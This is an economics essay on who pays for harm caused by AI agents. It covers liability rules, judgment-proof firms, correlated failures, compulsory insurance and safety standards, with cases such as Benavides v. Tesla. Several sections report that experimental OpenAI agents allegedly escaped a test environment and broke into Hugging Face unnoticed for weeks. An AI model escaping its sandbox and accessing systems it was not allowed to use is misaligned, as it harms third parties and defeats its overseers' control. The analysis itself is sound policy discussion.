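Bearing only part of a loss has the same effect on a buyer's choice as underweighting it. In Spence's model, buyers who see the risk correctly but bear a fifth of it give sellers the same incentive as buyers who bear all of it but act as if it were a fifth of its true size. Better information helps only with underweighting. The two effects multiply, so a buyer who bears a fifth of the loss and gives it a quarter of its proper weight will choose as if it were one-twentieth of its true size.

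In principle, the other people could pay the user to switch. Switching would cost the user 70 cents per task and save everyone else $7.20, so a payment of $1 per task would leave both sides better off. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that such bargains could solve the problem if they cost nothing to arrange.

A company's clients can bargain over its use of agents when they sign a contract, but Avila could not have bargained with every driver who might come down her street.

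### A break-in with no customer

The driver in Katy was a customer and could have decided that the system wasn't worth the risk. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. No customer had chosen these agents or could have demanded safer ones.

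Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords or keys that its services use. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models, and was still checking whether the break-in had affected customers' or partners' data. Even a victim that loses nothing irreplaceable has to pay for the investigation and repairs.

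California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment in the weeks before the attack. The state calls OpenAI's conduct a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the public at large (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It wants a judge to make the company change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay civil penalties.

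These are allegations, and the case is at an early stage. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

A state can bring such a case even when the direct victim has little interest in suing. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. A company like Hugging Face may prefer to keep good relations with a large AI developer, even though other people would benefit if a lawsuit made the developer more careful.

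### When the responsible party cannot pay

A lawsuit can make someone pay for the harm they cause only if they have enough money. The freelancer in the earlier example has $21,000. If an agent destroys $20,000 of the freelancer's own work and $80,000 of other people's, the freelancer has only $1,000 left to compensate the others. Someone who can't pay in full for the harm they may cause is called judgment-proof, and the threat of being sued doesn't fully deter them.

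The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is

$100 billion ÷ 1,000 = $100 million

but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay at most

$1 billion ÷ 1,000 = $1 million

The firm therefore has a financial reason to count only 1% of the harm. A precaution that halved the risk would save society an average of $50 million, but would reduce the firm's expected payments by only $500,000. If the precaution cost $800,000, the firm would save money by skipping it.

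The legal rule can affect whether a firm takes a precaution. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would treat the $800,000 precaution as reasonable care, a firm that took it would avoid liability and save the full $1 million, so the precaution would be worthwhile. But the firm would still refuse any precaution that cost more than $1 million, even one that would save society $50 million.

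Shavell also showed that a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance, which would mainly benefit the victims. Full cover for this risk would cost at least $100 million, the average claim, whereas the firm expects to lose only $1 million without it.

Drivers can be judgment-proof too. Texas requires them to carry only $30,000 of liability insurance for one person's injury or death, about 0.2% of the $14.2 million value of a statistical life. Some drivers have far more coverage or large savings, but victims often have good reason to sue the manufacturer as well.

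### Failures that strike everyone at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects ten losses a year, or $10 million in claims. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $20 million in only about one year in 600, so an insurer with $20 million available can nearly always pay.

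Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI agent, and the only danger is a faulty update that makes every copy fail on the same day. Each company still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million in a given year, and the average total loss is still $10 million a year. But the insurer owes nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the other. If it has $20 million, each customer receives $2,000 of its $1 million claim. Each additional customer adds another $1 million to what the insurer owes in that year, whereas additional customers make losses more predictable when the failures are independent.

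Software failed in this way in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a company that insures against such outages, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10–20% of that loss. An AI agent with permission to change records could do more lasting damage than a computer that won't start.

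Failures that happen together can also do more harm than the same number of separate ones. If one hospital's systems fail, ambulances can take patients to another, but if every hospital in the region relies on the same agent and it fails, there may be nowhere to take them. Each hospital that chooses the popular agent adds to this danger but has little reason to consider the effect on patients elsewhere. The popular agent may still be the best choice, because its seller can learn from more failures and repair every copy at once.

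### Harm that victims cannot trace

Victims can't sue if they don't know who harmed them. The Record reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI publicly came forward five days later. A small business with no security staff might never have noticed the intrusion. If an agent leaks a password and a thief uses it a year later, the victim may be unable to tell which of many services it came from.

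If victims can trace only one case in five to the seller, the seller will pay for only a fifth of the harm, even if it pays in full each time it loses in court. Courts could correct this by multiplying the damages by five, so a seller who caused an $80,000 loss would pay $400,000. Economists use this argument to justify some punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. But larger awards also leave more defendants unable to pay.

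### What product liability can repair

If the law made users pay for all the harm their agents caused, s would in effect rise to one. The standard agent in the table would then leave the user $5 worse off per task and the safer one would leave them $1.50 better off, so a well-informed user would switch to the safer one. If the seller instead had to pay for the harm to others and added the expected cost to its prices, the standard agent would cost $8 more per task and the safer one 80 cents more, so the user would make the same choice.

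Holding sellers liable has an advantage when buyers underweight rare failures, because even a buyer who never thinks about the failure will notice a price that is $8 higher per task. The seller is also usually better able to pay and to make the product safer. But users may take less care if they know somebody else will pay for their mistakes. Courts can limit this by dividing responsibility between the seller and the user.

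A jury did this in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. Tesla argued that he was solely to blame, partly because he had overridden the system's speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator.

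In August 2025 the federal jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge upheld the award of about $243 million against Tesla in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the verdict may not be final.

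The case shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer partly responsible for a bystander's death even when the driver was inattentive and had overridden part of the system. We can't infer from it who will win the Katy case, because the cars used different systems and the driver in Katy was pressing the accelerator all the way down.

The award is large compared with the value of a statistical life, even though one of the two victims survived. If Tesla paid $243 million for one death in 17 and nothing for the others, it would pay about $14 million per death on average. But the award is small compared with Tesla's revenue from FSD subscriptions. If all of the roughly 870,000 monthly subscribers paid $99 a month, they would bring in $243 million in about three months. The verdict also came more than six years after the crash, and a seller may give less weight to a distant, uncertain payment than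 to the revenue from launching a product this year.

### Doubts about product liability

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that product liability may cost more than it is worth. They reasoned that market forces and regulation already give the makers of widely sold products strong reasons to make them safe, and that many victims have insurance that pays for part of their losses. They also estimated that for every dollar victims receive, about another dollar goes to lawyers and administration.

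John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied to Polinsky and Shavell in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the evidence was too weak to show that liability does so little for safety. They thought Polinsky and Shavell relied too much on markets and regulators, which often miss dangers. They also objected to judging the law only by its effects on safety and compensation, because it also gives injured people a way to hold a company accountable for wronging them.

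The argument from market forces is weak when failures are too rare for customers to compare products, and weaker still for bystanders, who aren't customers. The cost of litigation is a more serious objection, but it doesn't always outweigh the benefit of liability. In the running example, victims of the safer agent lose 80 cents per task. If compensating them costs another 80 cents, society's gain from that agent falls from $1.50 to 70 cents per task, still much better than the $5 per task lost with the standard agent. But if liability didn't persuade anyone to switch, the legal costs would only add to the loss.

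Liability also does nothing about the part of a loss that a defendant can't pay, and a victim can't use it against an unknown culprit.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could make firms buy insurance against the harm they might do to others. If insurers can estimate the risk, each firm then pays for its expected harm every year, even if no disaster happens. In Shavell's example, a firm whose own expected loss is $1 million would pay a premium of more than $100 million for full cover. If the insurer would halve that premium in return for the firm halving its risk, the firm would have a reason to spend up to $50 million to do it.

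Insurance can make a firm less careful, a problem called moral hazard. If the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, a fully insured firm saves nothing by preventing accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a firm, charge it more if it is dangerous, make it pay part of each claim or refuse to cover it. But they have sometimes underpriced coverage to win customers, or encouraged firms to complete checklists that did little for safety.

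Trout finds insurance most promising for catastrophes that harm people other than customers, where market pressure is weakest. The paper proposes requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. One specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, would insure all of these developers. A developer could not meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer it owns, because the risk would stay within the same business. Trout prefers this scheme to a broad requirement with low limits, which would cover routine losses and leave out the largest ones.

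One insurer for the whole industry could afford to study the risk closely and wouldn't need to lower its standards to compete. But its customers would all be in one industry, so the same flaw could affect several of them. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, reports that the company did not fund the research.

The Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States, is a precedent. It requires operators to buy private insurance, and all of them to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the insurance covers. The act limits the industry's liability to roughly what these two sources would provide, about $16 billion, so most of a $100 billion loss would fall on victims or taxpayers. An AI scheme with a similar limit would make developers take into account more of the harm they might cause, but not all of it.

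Private insurers have been moving away from covering some AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The Financial Times had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

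An insurer may exclude a new risk because it has no reliable failure rate to base a price on, so these exclusions don't show that AI is too dangerous to insure. Specialised insurers may then sell separate cover. But a small company that loses its cover and keeps using an agent becomes more judgment-proof. Losses its insurer would have covered now fall on the company or, if it can't pay, on the people harmed.

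### Minimum standards

A safety standard works even if the firm is too poor to pay damages or its victims would never identify it, because the firm has to comply before anyone is harmed. A regulator could require backups that an agent can't delete, or monitoring that alerts a developer within minutes when its agents leave a test environment. Monitoring can also strengthen liability by making harm easier to trace.

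Shavell argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation has the advantage when firms can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape being sued, and liability when firms know much more than the regulator about the dangers and the cost of preventing them. A developer that changes its AI agent every month will know more about it than any regulator, but may also be able to cause more harm than it can pay for. This is a reason to use both, with regulatory standards for precautions that are clearly worthwhile and liability for dangers the regulator hasn't foreseen.

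If California wins its case, the court's orders could work like a standard for OpenAI, and the state could obtain those orders without adding up every victim's losses. But they would come after the break-in and would not directly bind OpenAI's competitors.

### How liability can lower investment in safety

Most businesses don't build their own AI models, so a rule for the developer also affects the companies that buy from it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs, but they pay when it makes a mistake, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancellation.

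The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much to spend on further training of its own, and chooses how much to sell. The provider's training makes the model safer for every agency, but the provider may spend too little on it because it has to bargain over its fees and receives only part of the benefit. An agency's own training helps only that agency. Competition tends to make agencies spend more on this training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals.

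Tsoy then makes the provider liable for accidents as well. The incentive to invest in safety is proportional to

(1 − a − w) × b

Here 1 is the highest price any consumer would pay, and w is the cost of running the model (not the decision weight from earlier sections). The other costs of each sale are a, which includes accidents that training can't prevent, and b, the cost of accidents that training can reduce. More liability raises b, so preventing an accident saves more money. But more liability can also raise a. This makes the product more expensive and reduces sales, so making each sale safer saves less in total.

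In this invented example, the highest price is $100 and the costs that training can't reduce come to $40 per sale:

| | Highest price minus unavoidable costs | Cost of preventable accidents | Incentive to invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability for the provider | $60 | $1.00 | 60 |
| New liability, largely for preventable accidents | $59 | $1.50 | 88.5 |
| New liability, mostly for unpreventable accidents | $50 | $1.10 | 55 |

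The total number of accidents falls in the last row, despite the lower investment, because sales fall by about a sixth, from 60 to 50 on the same scale, while accidents per sale rise by less than a tenth. Liability can reduce harm by discouraging a dangerous activity as well as by making it safer.

If a regulator only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the model predicts no change in safety. The provider raises its fees enough to cover the new cost, and everyone's profits stay the same. This result assumes that every firm can pay. If a small agency would go bankrupt before compensating its victims, moving its liability to a wealthy provider would work more like new liability, because someone would now pay for harm that previously went uncompensated.

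In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard raises investment if it is stricter than what firms already do. If it is too strict, firms may stop using the AI or the provider may leave the market. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one business customer, a weak standard could make the product less safe. Tsoy attributes the different result partly to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition. Because the results are so sensitive to the models' assumptions, I would be cautious about using either model to predict what a particular rule would do.

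Tsoy's model is also limited to common, less harmful errors, and excludes catastrophes by design. It assumes that regulators enforce standards perfectly and that accidents become steadily rarer as firms collect more training data, but a firm may have no data on a failure it has never seen. The warning about liability for unpreventable harm could still apply to catastrophes, if the threat of a huge lawsuit drives useful products off the market without making the remaining ones safer.

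### Whether large AI companies have enough to lose

The largest AI companies are worth far more than the firm in Shavell's example. A company worth $1 trillion could, in theory, pay for $100 billion of harm and keep most of its value. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that harm, it would expect to pay the full $100 million, so it would have reason to take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. It could also lose customers, staff and political support. If a disaster would destroy half the company's value, its expected loss at the same odds would be $500 million, five times the expected harm to the public, and it might even take more care than that harm justifies.

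I think this argument is strong for a deleted database or a single death, as long as victims can trace the harm and win in court. It is weaker for the largest disasters. A company's market value depends on the profits investors expect, and a disaster could destroy those profits just as thousands of people sue. The company may also expect the government to rescue it if too many other businesses depend on its products.

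Competition can also weaken the incentive. Trout lists a race for market share among the pressures on AI developers. Suppose a three-month delay for testing would halve the trillion-dollar company's expected payments, saving $50 million. If the delay also added one percentage point to the company's chance of losing $500 billion in value to a rival, it would cost the company an average of $5 billion, so the company would release the product on time. But most of the value it feared losing would have gone to the rival, so the delay might have cost society very little.

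A disaster could also damage the reputation of the whole industry, as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did in 1979. If a disaster at any one of five AI companies would cost each of them $100 billion, a company deciding whether to take a precaution has reason to count only its own loss. Trout adds that safety research is expensive and that competitors can use the results, so each company has a reason to let others pay for it. Founders may also be overconfident, so even a company with a lot to lose could take too little care.

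The Hugging Face break-in happened at OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies. Even a company that takes every worthwhile precaution will have some accidents, so the break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI had too little at stake. If California proves that OpenAI missed clear warnings for weeks, that would be better evidence that its size and reputation did not make it careful enough. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards. If it has, that would suggest that publicity and legal pressure can have some effect after a failure.

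A wealthy developer's assets also protect victims only if the law lets them claim against the developer. When a small company builds a product on a large developer's model, a court may hold only the small company responsible. The developer then has little to lose from that failure despite its wealth, and the company that victims can sue may have no money.
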